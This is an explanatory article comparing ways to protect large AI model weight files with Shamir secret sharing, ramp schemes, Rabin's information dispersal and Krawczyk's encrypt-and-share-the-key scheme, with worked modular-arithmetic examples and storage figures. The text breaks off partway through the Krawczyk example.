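# Secret sharing a model's weight file or only its encryption key

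## What is being split, and who holds the pieces?

Secret sharing divides a piece of data among several holders so that a large enough group of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented it in 1979, mainly to protect cryptographic keys, which are short. An AI developer can use it to put a trained model under joint control, so that no single employee, data centre or thief can obtain the model alone. The developer can either split the model's file, or encrypt the file and split only the key. Each holder's piece is as large as the file in the first case and a few dozen bytes in the second, though the second also leaves one large encrypted file to store elsewhere.

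### The weight file

A trained language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a weight file. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. The file's size, |W|, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter, which is two at 16 bits and one at 8 bits.

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released for download on 29 October 2026, has about one trillion parameters, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Its weights therefore take up about 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, or 1 TB at 8 bits. Developers often compress further and accept some loss of accuracy. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts the 4-bit version at about 610 GB, more than the expected 500 GB, probably because some of the numbers stay at higher precision. The model uses only about 52 billion parameters at each step,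 which reduces the computation needed to run it, but the file still has to contain all trillion. The model card for the Chinese model Kimi K3, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. These would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits, but NVIDIA describes the weights as being in a 4-bit format, which would bring the file down to roughly 1.4 TB.

Anyone may download these two models, so nobody needs to guard them. They are used here to indicate size because developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) already put the largest models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. The weights matter more than other files, RAND explained, because a thief who has them no longer needs the computing power, data and know-how that went into training. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which is harder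 to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The owner cannot take back a leaked file, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked this way.

### Encryption leaves a key to protect

Encryption at rest is the usual way to protect a stored file. A cipher combines the file with a key, typically 256 random bits (32 bytes), to produce a ciphertext about as long as the file. Anyone with the key can turn the ciphertext back into the file. The ciphertext looks like noise to everyone else, so the owner can leave it in ordinary cloud storage.

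The owner then has a key to protect, and encrypting that key only produces another one to protect. Shamir (1979) started from this problem in *How to Share a Secret*. A key kept in a single well-guarded place is safe from most thieves, but it can be lost through one computer failure, sudden death or act of sabotage. Copies in several places guard against that loss but give thieves more places to try. Three decades later, Resch and Plank described the same problem in *AONT-RS*, a presentation of a commercial storage system, and added that whoever loses the key also loses the data.

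A threshold scheme avoids the dilemma by turning a secret into n shares, so that any t of them recover it but t − 1 do not. This is usually written "t of n", and a group of at least t holders is called a quorum. With three of five, the owner can lose any two shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who takes any two cannot recover it. Any three holders can act without the other two. Three can also block any use of the secret by refusing, since the remaining two fall short of the threshold.

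Mechanical locks can do the same thing, but clumsily. Shamir cited a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Even requiring three people out of five takes ten padlocks, one to keep out each possible pair, and six keys per person. Shamir's scheme replaces the padlocks with one number per holder.

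### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

The scheme relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. For a threshold of three, the secret is the height of a parabola at x = 0, and each holder gets the height at a different nonzero x.

Suppose that the secret is 5. The calculation runs modulo 13, which means that only the remainder after division by 13 counts, so that 21 becomes 8. The modulus has to be a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. The dealer (the name that the textbook The Joy of Cryptography gives to whoever makes the shares) draws two random numbers between 0 and 12, say 4 and 2, and writes down the parabola

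q(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x² (mod 13).

Holder 1 receives q(1), holder 2 receives q(2), and so on:

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 + 12 + 18 = 35 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 + 16 + 32 = 53 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 + 20 + 50 = 75 | 10 |

The dealer then destroys the parabola and any spare copy of the secret.

When holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, they can compute the height at zero, which for every parabola equals 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3). Here that gives 33 − 24 + 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 13. A different trio uses different multipliers, which depend only on the holders' numbers and are not secret. For holders 2, 4 and 5 the multipliers are 12, 8 and 7, and the sum 12·8 + 8·1 + 7·10 = 174 also leaves a remainder of 5.

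Suppose instead that a thief has only the shares of holders 1 and 2, which are 11 and 8. By the same formula, the secret is 33 − 24 + q(3), or 9 plus the share the thief is missing. If that share is 0, the secret is 9; if it is 1, the secret is 10; and as it runs from 0 to 12, the secret takes every value from 0 to 12 exactly once. Each candidate secret has its own parabola through the two stolen points. The secret 0 goes with 5x + 6x², the secret 7 with 7 + x + 3x², and the secret 12 with 12 + 12x². Since the dealer drew the two coefficients at random, the stolen shares are equally likely whatever the secret is, so the thief knows no more about it than before the theft.

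Because the arithmetic is modulo 13, a share of 11 rules out no value of the secret. With ordinary positive whole numbers, the thief could infer from that share that the secret is not above 11.

A real secret is far longer than one small number, so Shamir advised cutting it into blocks and sharing each block separately. A 256-bit key makes sixteen two-byte blocks, and a 2 TB weight file makes a trillion. Each block gets its own parabola with fresh random coefficients. The arithmetic is the same for both, and each share is as long as the whole secret.

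That length partly determines who can hold a share. Shamir imagined company executives each holding a share on a small magnetic card, and suggested giving the president three shares and each vice-president two, so that senior executives would count for more towards the threshold. A share of a key fits on such a card, or on a sheet of paper in a safe. A share of a weight file needs disks, a machine to read them and a fast connection, so in practice its holder will be a data centre, whose staff and administrators can also reach the share.

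### Two meanings of "learns nothing"

A faster computer would not help the thief with two shares in the example, because those two shares contain no information about the secret. This property is called information-theoretic secrecy, or perfect secrecy, and it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power and time.

A ciphertext, by contrast, does contain the weight file. Somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt the ciphertext under every possible 256-bit key, and among some 10⁷⁷ results practically only one would look like a working model. The file is protected by the amount of work needed to recover it. This weaker guarantee, called computational secrecy, holds as long as nobody can break the cipher with feasible computing power.

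Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) sketches a definition that covers both computational and perfect secrecy. An attacker knows two secrets of the same length, receives fewer shares of one of them than the threshold, and must guess which secret was shared. Under computational secrecy, no efficient procedure does noticeably better than random guessing. Under perfect secrecy, no procedure does better at all, because the shares of the two secrets have exactly the same probability distribution. The definition rules out even a scheme that hides most of the file but lets the attacker confirm a suspicion about the rest.

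Krawczyk considered the weaker guarantee a small sacrifice, because most installations of a perfect scheme end up with only computational secrecy anyway. For instance, the dealer may encrypt the shares to send them out, or take the coefficients from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. Truly random coefficients and delivery by hand are easy to arrange for a 32-byte key but much harder for terabytes of data.

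### One file, five holders, four arrangements

A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has a 2 TB weight file. Its owner has four ways to let any three of five holders recover the file.

- Whole-file sharing applies Shamir's scheme to the weight file itself, so that each of the five holders keeps a 2 TB share.
- Key sharing encrypts the file, keeps the 2 TB ciphertext in one ordinary store and gives each holder a 32-byte share of the key.
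- Information dispersal, a method that Michael Rabin published in 1989, codes the file into five fragments of about 667 GB, any three of which rebuild it, and gives no secrecy by itself.
- Krawczyk's scheme encrypts the file, disperses the ciphertext as 667 GB fragments and shares the key among the same five holders.

Resch and Plank remark that ordinary encryption is itself a kind of two-of-two sharing, with the ciphertext as one piece and the key as the other, because neither is useful alone. Key sharing extends this by splitting the key itself, so an attacker needs the ciphertext and three of the five key shares, all of which may be stored in different places with different protections.

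All four arrangements protect only stored copies. A server has to decrypt the weights to compute answers to users' questions, and RAND observes that the common uses of these models require them to be available online around the clock. While a model is in service, readable weights therefore exist on the machines that run it, and an attacker who takes over one of those machines can steal them without the ciphertext or any holder's help. Recovery also exposes the weights, though for a shorter time, because a quorum that rebuilds a weight file produces a complete copy on some machine. The same happens in Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques with a shared key, where the signing device assembles a temporary copy of the whole key from three cards and destroys it afterwards. Sharing is therefore most useful for backups, retired models and finished models awaiting release.

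The test for these stored copies is an attack in two stages. First, the attacker copies stored data. In key sharing, this is the ciphertext, which a careless contractor or a badly configured cloud account could expose all at once. In the arrangements without a central store, the attacker copies whatever is within reach on the holders' disks, but does not yet have three holders' complete shares. Later, perhaps after years, the attacker compromises a quorum by hacking, bribing or threatening three holders, and obtains what they hold at that time. The owner may have noticed the theft by then and changed the shares, the key or both, but cannot alter or delete the copy the attacker already has.

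## Why must each perfectly secret share be as large as the weight file?

In Shamir's scheme, each share of a weight file is as large as the file itself. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983) proved in *On Secret Sharing Systems* that no scheme can use smaller shares if any t holders can recover the secret and any t − 1 learn nothing about it.

### Counting the values of the missing share

The proof applies to every possible scheme, so it doesn't rely on polynomials. Suppose any three of five holders can recover the file, and a thief with unlimited computing power has the shares of holders 1 and 2.

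Those two shares reveal nothing, so every file that was possible before the theft must still be possible afterwards. If the thief could rule out even one file, the shares would have revealed something about the secret.

The thief does not have holder 3's share but can try every possible value for it. Each file that is still possible must be consistent with at least one of these values. No value can be consistent with two different files, because the three holders would then have the same shares for both files and could not tell which one to rebuild. Holder 3's share must therefore have at least as many possible values as there are possible files.

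A 2 TB file has 16 trillion bits, so there are 2 to the power of 16 trillion possible files of that size, and a share needs 16 trillion bits, or 2 TB, to take that many values. If the share were one bit shorter, it could take only half as many values, and someone who stole two shares could rule out at least half of all files. In the small example modulo 13, the thirteen values of the missing share led to thirteen different secrets. With only twelve values, one of those secrets could have been ruled out.

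The choice of holder 3 was arbitrary, so the argument applies to all five holders. A two-of-five or five-of-five scheme also needs shares of the same size.

The argument assumes that the thief has unlimited computing power. If secrecy only has to hold against feasible computation, the stolen shares can rule out almost every file, as long as the thief cannot work out which ones. This is why shares can be shorter than the secret in the computational setting, as Bellare and Rogaway (2007) point out in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*.

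### The same bound in terms of entropy

Karnin and colleagues stated their theorem in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a secret S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because a guess is more likely to be right. Entropy is also roughly the average number of bits needed to write the value down.

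Write V₁, V₂ and V₃ for the shares, and H(S | V₁, V₂) for the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the first two are known. Then

H(V₃) ≥ H(S | V₁, V₂) − H(S | V₁, V₂, V₃) = H(S) − 0.

Two shares reveal nothing about the file, so the uncertainty before the third share arrives is the file's full entropy, H(S). The third share reduces it to zero, because three shares determine the file. A share cannot remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so each share's entropy must be at least H(S).

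*On the Size of Shares for Secret Sharing Schemes* (Capocelli, De Santis and colleagues, 1993) strengthens this result by showing that the third share must contain at least H(S) bits of uncertainty even for somebody who already has the other two. The owner therefore cannot save space by storing the third share as a short correction to the others.

They also found that some non-threshold schemes need shares larger than the secret. Suppose that four holders A, B, C and D share a secret so that the pairs A and B, B and C, and C and D can each recover it, but no other pair can. Then either B or C needs a share at least 50% larger than the secret, which would be at least 3 TB for a 2 TB file.

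### Ten terabytes of shares, four of randomness

In the running example, the bound requires five shares of 2 TB each, or 10 TB in all. Krawczyk gave the same overhead, 400%, for a database shared among five servers. Five ordinary copies would take up the same space but survive the loss of any four, while the shares survive the loss of only two.

The dealer also needs a large amount of random data. Shamir's scheme uses t − 1 fresh random coefficients for every block of the file, which comes to (t − 1)|W|, or 4 TB here. No perfect threshold scheme can use less when the file's entropy equals its length. A result by Capocelli and colleagues implies that each of three shares has at least 2 TB of entropy even when the other two are known, so the three together have at least 6 TB. The file accounts for 2 TB of that, and the dealer's random choices must supply the rest.

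If the dealer used the same two coefficients for every byte, holder 1 could recover the file alone. Each byte of holder 1's share would be the corresponding byte of the file plus the same constant, so holder 1 could try all 256 possible values of the constant and see which one produced a sensible file.

The number of holders limits how small the blocks can be. Shamir's scheme works in any field, meaning a set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide without leaving the set. Karnin and colleagues noted that the field must have more elements than there are holders, because each holder needs a different nonzero x. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira, 2025) gives an example with a field of four elements, each written with two bits. The example splits a 1,024-bit secret into 512 of these elements and shares it among three holders, any two of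 whom can recover it. Each share is also 1,024 bits long.

A field of 256 elements suits computers better, since each element fits exactly into one byte and the field allows up to 255 holders. Programmers use a special multiplication rule for bytes that allows division, because division does not always work with ordinary remainders modulo 256, where 2 × 128 leaves zero. Remainders modulo the next prime, 257, also allow division, but they sometimes produce the value 256, which does not fit into a byte. With the byte rule, a dealer turns a 2 TB file into two trillion parabolas, each defined by one byte of the file and two random bytes.

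### How far compression lowers the bill

The theorem concerns the file's entropy, which equals its length on disk only if nothing in the file is predictable. Aureliano and colleagues add this qualification to the bound and assume that the owner has already compressed the secret. The owner has to compress the file before sharing it, because the bytes of a Shamir share are uniformly random and cannot be compressed. The compression also has to be lossless for the holders to recover the original weights exactly.

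Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format called BFloat16 (BF16). One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size) and seven give the fraction, which fixes the exact value within that range. The sign and fraction are close to random, but the exponents are more predictable because most weights in a trained model have similar sizes. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and that the eight exponent bits contain about 2.6 bits of entropy.

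The compression method DFloat11 leaves the sign and fraction unchanged and rewrites the exponents in a Huffman code, which gives the most common values the shortest codes. Across fifteen models, it reduced the files to between 68% and 72% of their original size. The largest, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, shrank from 812 GB to 551 GB, and the decompressed weights matched the originals bit for bit. At 70%, the file in the running example would shrink from 2 TB to 1.4 TB. Five shares would take up 7 TB instead of 10 TB, and the dealer would need 2.8 TB of random data.

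Later work has hardly improved on this. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three models and derived a lower limit of about 10.6 bits per weight, which would make the running example's file 1.33 TB. Its own format, designed for speed, saves up to 30%. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a compression ratio of up to 1.455, a saving of about 31%. It also calculates that, for numbers following a bell curve, compressing the sign and fraction along with the exponent would save only another 0.08 bits per weight. *Unweight*, from the internet company Cloudflare, reports a smaller saving of 15–22% for a system meant for running models.

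*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the entropy of weights much lower, at a half to a tenth of the stored width, across formats from 16 bits down to 4. For BF16 this is hard to reconcile with the other measurements, because even half the stored width is 8 bits per weight, and the sign and fraction alone take up nearly all of that. But the other groups measured weights one at a time. Patterns across many weights could in principle lower the entropy of the whole file, so 10.6 bits per weight is an upper limit.

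Much of the saving is possible because the 16-bit format wastes space, so compression saves less when weights are stored in a tighter format. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports savings of only 9.8% to 14.8% for language models already stored at 8 bits per weight. At those rates, each share of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits would still be about 850 to 900 GB.

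Compression also slightly weakens secrecy. The length of the shares now depends on how well the file compressed, so a thief can learn something about the file from that length. A careful owner would therefore pad the compressed file to a fixed length. Compression also does little to make whole-file sharing more attractive than encrypting the file, because an owner can compress the file before encrypting it and shrink the ciphertext by the same proportion.

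### Ramp schemes give up some secrecy for size

The other way to avoid the bound is to weaken the requirement that t − 1 holders learn nothing. In a ramp scheme, any t holders can recover the file and any p holders learn nothing, where p may be smaller than t − 1. Groups between those two sizes learn some information about the file, and more with each added share.

The shares can then be as small as |W|/(t − p). The first p shares contain no information about the file, so the remaining t − p must together supply all of it. With perfect secrecy, p is t − 1, so a single share must supply the whole file and its size is again |W|.

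Cryptographers also call this packed secret sharing, because each polynomial carries several pieces of the file instead of one. The earlier parabola,

q(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x² (mod 13),

can serve as an example without any change to its numbers. In Shamir's scheme the secret was 5, while 4 and 2 were random. Now let the secret be the pair 5 and 4, with only the 2 random. The five shares are still 11, 8, 9, 1 and 10, and any three of them still determine the parabola, but each share is now half as long as the secret. For a 2 TB weight file, each holder would keep 1 TB. The total would be 5 TB, and the dealer would need only 1 TB of random data.

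A thief with holder 1's share knows that the two secret numbers and the random one add up to 11 modulo 13. Every pair of secret numbers remains possible, since there is always a random number that makes up the difference. With holder 2's share as well, the thief can eliminate the random number. If a and b are the two secret numbers, what remains is

3a + 2b = 10 (mod 13).

Only thirteen of the 169 possible pairs satisfy this equation, including (5, 4), (0, 5) and (7, 1). The thief has learned half of the secret, as measured by entropy, but knows neither number, because a and b can each still be anything from 0 to 12.

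Krawczyk objected to ramp schemes on this ground. He wrote that the amount of leaked information is easy to measure, but its significance and the difficulty of exploiting it are not. An attacker can efficiently discard candidate secrets after seeing far fewer shares than the threshold. In the example, a thief who suspects that the secret is the pair 5 and 5 can rule that out by checking the equation, and one who learns from another source that a is 5 can calculate b from the same equation.

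For model weights, the measured amount can be misleading. Suppose the owner shares an uncompressed BF16 file this way, byte by byte, with the two bytes of each weight as a and b. Two stolen shares give the thief one equation per weight, which accounts for 8 of its 16 stored bits. But each weight contained only about 10.6 bits of uncertainty, so around 2.6 bits remain, equivalent to a choice between six equally likely values. The thief nominally has half of the file but about three quarters of its information. Compressing the file first would bring the proportion back to about half. The owner can't tell from either figure whether the thief could assemble a usable model.

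Defenders of ramp schemes can cite Karnin and colleagues, who showed ten years before Krawczyk's objection how to protect a 1,000-bit secret by giving each of ten or more holders only 100 bits. Any ten holders can recover the secret, while any nine still have 100 bits of uncertainty about each 100-bit segment. This might be good enough for a secret made of unrelated passwords, since nine holders could not work out any one of them. It is weaker protection for a weight file, because a thief can predict part of each number. Karnin and colleagues also warned that nine holders may know a good deal about several segments taken together.

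A better defence is that the owner chooses p and can keep it at two by raising the threshold instead. The table lists the options for a 2 TB file and five holders.

| Holders needed to recover the file | Largest group that learns nothing | Each share | All five shares | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 TB | 10 TB | 4 TB |
| 3 | 1 | 1 TB | 5 TB | 1 TB |
| 4 | 2 | 1 TB | 5 TB | 2 TB |
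| 5 | 2 | 667 GB | 3.3 TB | 1.3 TB |

With a threshold of four, two stolen shares reveal nothing, just as in Shamir's three-of-five scheme. A third reveals half of the file, whereas in Shamir's scheme it would reveal all of it. Krawczyk's objection is much weaker here, because nothing leaks until a thief has enough shares to break the perfect scheme. However, the file survives the loss of only one share rather than two, and with a threshold of five it does not survive the loss of any.

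## What does Rabin's information dispersal save, and what does it reveal?

A ramp scheme's shares are smallest when the owner sets p to zero, which gives up guaranteed secrecy against even a single holder. Each piece of the 2 TB file is then |W|/t, or 667 GB, and the dealer needs no random data. No method can make the pieces smaller if any three must be enough to rebuild the file, because three pieces must together contain all of it.

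This is information dispersal, which Rabin described in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989). In his patent on the method, *Scheme for information dispersal and reconstruction*, he gave its purpose as fault tolerance and load balancing, which means spreading data and traffic evenly over many machines. He wanted to use less storage than several full copies would take. The 1989 paper's title also mentions security, and later writers have disagreed about how much security the method provides.

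### Coding and recovering nine numbers

The dealer splits the file into groups of t numbers and gives each of the n holders a fixed list of t multipliers. To make a holder's fragment, the dealer multiplies the numbers in each group by the holder's corresponding multipliers and adds the products, which gives one sum per group. The lists are the rows of an n-by-t matrix. Any t of these rows must form an invertible matrix, so the sums of any t holders determine the t numbers in each group.

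The powers of each holder's number (1, x and x²) meet this condition. Take a file of nine numbers, 5, 4, 2, 7, 0, 3, 5, 4, 2, and calculate modulo 13 as before:

| Holder | Multipliers | Group 5, 4, 2 | Group 7, 0, 3 | Group 5, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 5, 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

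Each holder keeps three numbers, a third of the file.

Suppose that holders 1 and 3 lose their fragments. The owner takes the multipliers of holders 2, 4 and 5 and inverts that three-by-three matrix. If f₂, f₄ and f₅ are the three holders' entries for a group, the inverse gives

first number = 12f₂ + 8f₄ + 7f₅ (mod 13)

second number = 5f₂ + 10f₄ + 11f₅ (mod 13)

third number = 11f₂ + 6f₄ + 9f₅ (mod 13).

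For the first group, the entries 8, 1 and 10 produce 174, 160 and 184, which leave remainders of 5, 4 and 2. For the second, 6, 3 and 4 produce 124, 104 and 120, which leave remainders of 7, 0 and 3. Rabin pointed out that the owner has to invert the matrix only once. The same nine multipliers then recover every group. A 2 TB file has about 667 billion groups if each number is one byte.

The five fragments of the 2 TB file take up 3.33 TB. Three full copies would also survive any two losses but would take up 6 TB. The overhead falls further as the threshold approaches the number of holders. Rabin's examples used six pieces, with an overhead of 50% when any four can rebuild the file and 20% when five are needed.

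### The same parabola with nothing random in it

The entries for the first group, 11, 8, 9, 1 and 10, are the same as the five Shamir shares in the earlier example because both methods evaluate the parabola 5 + 4x + 2x² at the holders' numbers. In Shamir's scheme only the 5 was secret and the 4 and 2 were random, whereas in dispersal all three coefficients come from the file. Krawczyk notes that Shamir represents the information by the free coefficient and dispersal represents it by the whole polynomial, and that Shamir's choice is essential for perfect secrecy.

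| | Shamir's scheme | Ramp scheme with p = 1 | Dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from the file | 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 2 |
| Random coefficients | 4, 2 | 2 | none |
| Each piece of a 2 TB file | 2 TB | 1 TB | 667 GB |
| Possible values of the file's coefficients before a theft | 13 | 169 | 2,197 |
| Possible values after the theft of two pieces | 13 | 13 | 13 |

### Two fragments leave little to guess

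Let a, b and c be the three numbers in the first group. A thief who has the fragments of holders 1 and 2 knows that

a + b + c = 11 and a + 2b + 4c = 8 (mod 13).

So a = 1 + 2c and b = 10 − 3c. The thief cannot calculate any of the three numbers outright, but a correct guess at one gives the other two.

Some matrices leak more directly. *On the Confidentiality of Information Dispersal Algorithms and Their Erasure Codes* (Li, 2012) calls confidentiality weak when fewer than t fragments are enough to calculate some parts of the file explicitly, and strong when they are not. Confidentiality in the example would become weak if the owner added a holder numbered 12. That holder's multipliers would be 1, 12 and 1, and since 12 is the same as −1 modulo 13, the entry for the first group would be a − b + c = 3. Subtracting this from holder 1's entry leaves 2b = 8, so b is 4. These two fragments would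 reveal the middle number of every group, which is a third of the file.

Li proved that an owner can rule this out by using a matrix in which every square block of entries, of any size, is invertible. Rabin proposed one such matrix, now called a Cauchy matrix. To build it, the owner picks a different number xᵢ for each holder and a different number yⱼ for each position in the group, and uses 1/(xᵢ + yⱼ) as the multiplier.

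Strong confidentiality in this sense is much weaker than secrecy. Li wrote that dispersal provides only incremental confidentiality by information-theoretic standards, and *Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems* (2017), a survey, classifies it as "incremental security". Li argued that information-theoretic security is often extravagant and unnecessary in practice. That argument depends on the leaked information being difficult to extract, and for model weights extraction can be easy.

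A thief with two fragments of an uncompressed BF16 file can work out much of its contents. The fragments contain 1.33 TB, about the size of the entire file after compression. One byte of each weight is close to random, while the other has only about 2.6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the dealer codes three bytes at a time. Half of the groups then contain two predictable bytes and one random byte, or about 13 bits of uncertainty. Two fragments supply 16 bits about each group, so usually only one plausible candidate is left. The other groups contain one predictable byte and two random bytes, which leaves roughly six candidates. Compressing the file first would prevent this inference, though the two fragments would still contain two thirds of the information.

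### Even one fragment can confirm a guess

Dispersal also fails Krawczyk's test, which requires that an attacker be unable to tell which of two known files was shared. Because the coding uses no randomness, an attacker with a single stolen fragment can code a few groups of each file and see which results match the fragment. A holder could use this to check whether a supposedly new model is a copy of a public one. A holder with fragments of two successive versions could also see which parts of the model the developer had changed, because unchanged groups produce the same entries in both.

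Within a single file, equal groups produce equal entries. In the example, the group 5, 4, 2 occurs twice, so each holder's first and third entries are equal. Resch and Plank illustrated the effect in their talk with a bitmap picture. Large areas of one colour repeat the same bytes, so the picture's outlines are still recognisable in the output. *A Fast Fragmentation Algorithm For Data Protection In a Multi-Cloud Environment* (2018) compares this to electronic codebook mode, in which a cipher turns equal blocks of data into equal blocks of ciphertext.

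The demonstration is less damaging for weights than for pictures, because neighbouring weights are seldom equal. A fragment of a weight file would mostly look like noise, since nearly every group includes at least one almost random byte. Long runs of zeros would still stand out, because a group of zeros gives every holder a zero. Looking like noise also doesn't protect a fragment from somebody who has a second fragment or a file to compare it with.

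### Systematic codes store part of the file in the clear

In a systematic code, the first t fragments are the data itself, and the dealer calculates only the rest. For the group 5, 4, 2, holders 1, 2 and 3 would receive 5, 4 and 2. The dealer finds the parabola with these heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, and gives holders 4 and 5 its heights at x = 4 and 5, which are 12 and 8 modulo 13. Any three holders can still recover the group.

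A systematic code saves work because the dealer calculates two fragments instead of five, and the owner can read the file without decoding if the first three holders are available. Resch and Plank listed faster encoding among the advantages of their system, which uses such a code. They could use it safely because they first scrambled the data with an all-or-nothing transform.

If the weight file is unencrypted, a systematic code leaves a third of it readable in each of the first three fragments. How useful that third is depends on how the dealer cuts the file. If each number is a byte and the dealer takes three neighbouring bytes at a time, the first holder gets every third byte. For most of the weights that holder has any part of, it has only half. In Li's description, the dealer instead cuts the file into t long segments and combines the first number of each, then the second, and so on.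 The first holder would then receive the first third of the file in one piece, including many complete layers of the model.

A dealer can also expose part of the file by accident. In *SETH*, Bestavros (1989) described a chip that carried out Rabin's algorithm, and claimed that fewer than t fragments reveal nothing about any portion of the file. His worked example disperses the numbers 2, 4, 1, 14, 6, 8 among four sites, any two of which can recover them. The first site's multipliers are 1 and 0, so it stores 2, 1, 6, which is every other number in the file, unchanged.

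### Choosing the matrix at random is not encryption

Bestavros called the multipliers "secret keys" and argued that even a thief with enough fragments would find it very hard to rebuild the file without them. Rabin had suggested choosing the multipliers at random, but for recovery rather than secrecy. A random square matrix over a field of q elements is invertible with a probability of nearly 1 − 1/q, so random multipliers will probably allow recovery. With bytes, q is 256, so each trio of holders has about a 0.4% chance of being unable to rebuild the file. Three-of-five dispersal has ten possible trios, so the chance that at least one of them fails is up to 4%. The owner would have to check all ten or use a Cauchy matrix, which guarantees that every trio can rebuild the file.

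Rabin's design also does not try to hide the multipliers. Each piece has a header containing either the holder's multipliers or a number identifying them, so anyone who steals a piece will usually get the multipliers too.

An owner could keep the multipliers somewhere else, but they would make a very weak key. In the running example, a holder has only three multipliers. Each group whose contents the thief already knows gives one equation for them, so three suitable groups, or nine bytes, are enough to solve for all three. Many weight files begin with a list of the model's layers and their sizes, so a thief who knows the architecture can easily predict the bytes needed.

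A fresh random matrix for every group would prevent this and remove the repetitions, but the owner would have to store all the matrices. Resch and Plank calculated that each matrix is n times as large as the data it codes. A group of three bytes needs fifteen bytes of multipliers, so a 2 TB file needs 10 TB of them, as much as all five Shamir shares together. If each holder kept its own multipliers, it would store 2 TB of them in addition to its 667 GB fragment, which is more than in Shamir's scheme. A thief who took both would learn as much about the file as with a fixed matrix. The owner could generate the multipliers from a short secret seed, but this amounts to designing a cipher when well-tested ones already exist.

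### Surviving the loss of holders

Dispersal protects a file very well against loss. The owner loses the file only if at least three of the five pieces disappear. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of losing its piece, this happens about once in 100,000 cases. Two full copies take more space, 4 TB instead of 3.33 TB, and both disappear once in 10,000 cases. Three copies reduce the risk to one in a million but need 6 TB. These figures assume independent losses, so the owner should not keep several pieces in one building or under one administrator.

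A contributor to the mailing list of Tahoe-LAFS, an open-source storage system, said the main point of dispersal is very high reliability and any security features are a bonus. The contributor gave the example of a network in which any ten of sixteen fragments can rebuild the data. After four simultaneous failures, the network can still tolerate two more, as a RAID 6 disk array can.

A holder who returns an altered fragment can do more harm than one who returns nothing. If holder 4 reports 2 instead of 1 for the first group, the recovery formula turns 5, 4, 2 into 0, 1, 8, and the calculation gives no sign of the error. Rabin therefore proposed attaching an encrypted fingerprint to each fragment, a short remainder calculated from the whole fragment with a secret polynomial. A saboteur who does not know the polynomial has almost no chance of producing a false fragment that matches the fingerprint.

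Replacing a lost fragment also requires reading more data than replacing a share of a key. The owner has to read three fragments, 2 TB in all, to produce one new 667 GB fragment, and the machine that does this holds enough data to rebuild the weights.

None of this is a problem for a model that anyone may download. For a closed model, dispersal is suitable only if the owner encrypts the weight file first, so that the fragments contain ciphertext.

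## How does Krawczyk's scheme keep secrecy with short shares?

In 1993, Krawczyk combined encryption with Rabin's information dispersal and Shamir's secret sharing. Perfect secrecy still requires shares as long as the secret, but the scheme uses Shamir's method only for the 32-byte encryption key.

### Encrypting, dispersing and sharing the key

In the running example, the dealer works through four steps:

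1. Draw a random 256-bit key K and encrypt the weight file under it, which gives the ciphertext E.
2. Disperse E into five fragments, E₁ to E₅, any three of which rebuild it.
3. Apply Shamir's scheme to K with a threshold of three, which gives the key shares K₁ to K₅.
4. Send holder i the fragment Eᵢ and the key share Kᵢ.

To recover the file, three holders combine their fragments to rebuild E and their key shares to rebuild K. They then decrypt E with K.

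The nine-number file used earlier to illustrate dispersal, 5, 4, 2, 7, 0, 3, 5, 4, 2, can go through the same steps. Let the key be 7, and let a toy cipher add successive powers of the key to the numbers in the file, modulo 13. The powers are 7, 10, 5, 9, 11, 12, 6, 3 and 8, so the ciphertext is 12, 1, 7, 3, 11, 2, 11, 7, 10. The dealer disperses it with the same multipliers as before and shares the key with the parabola 7 + x + 3x²:

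| Holder | Key share | Fragment of the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3, 7, 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 0, 2, 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 11, 1, 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 10, 4, 10 |

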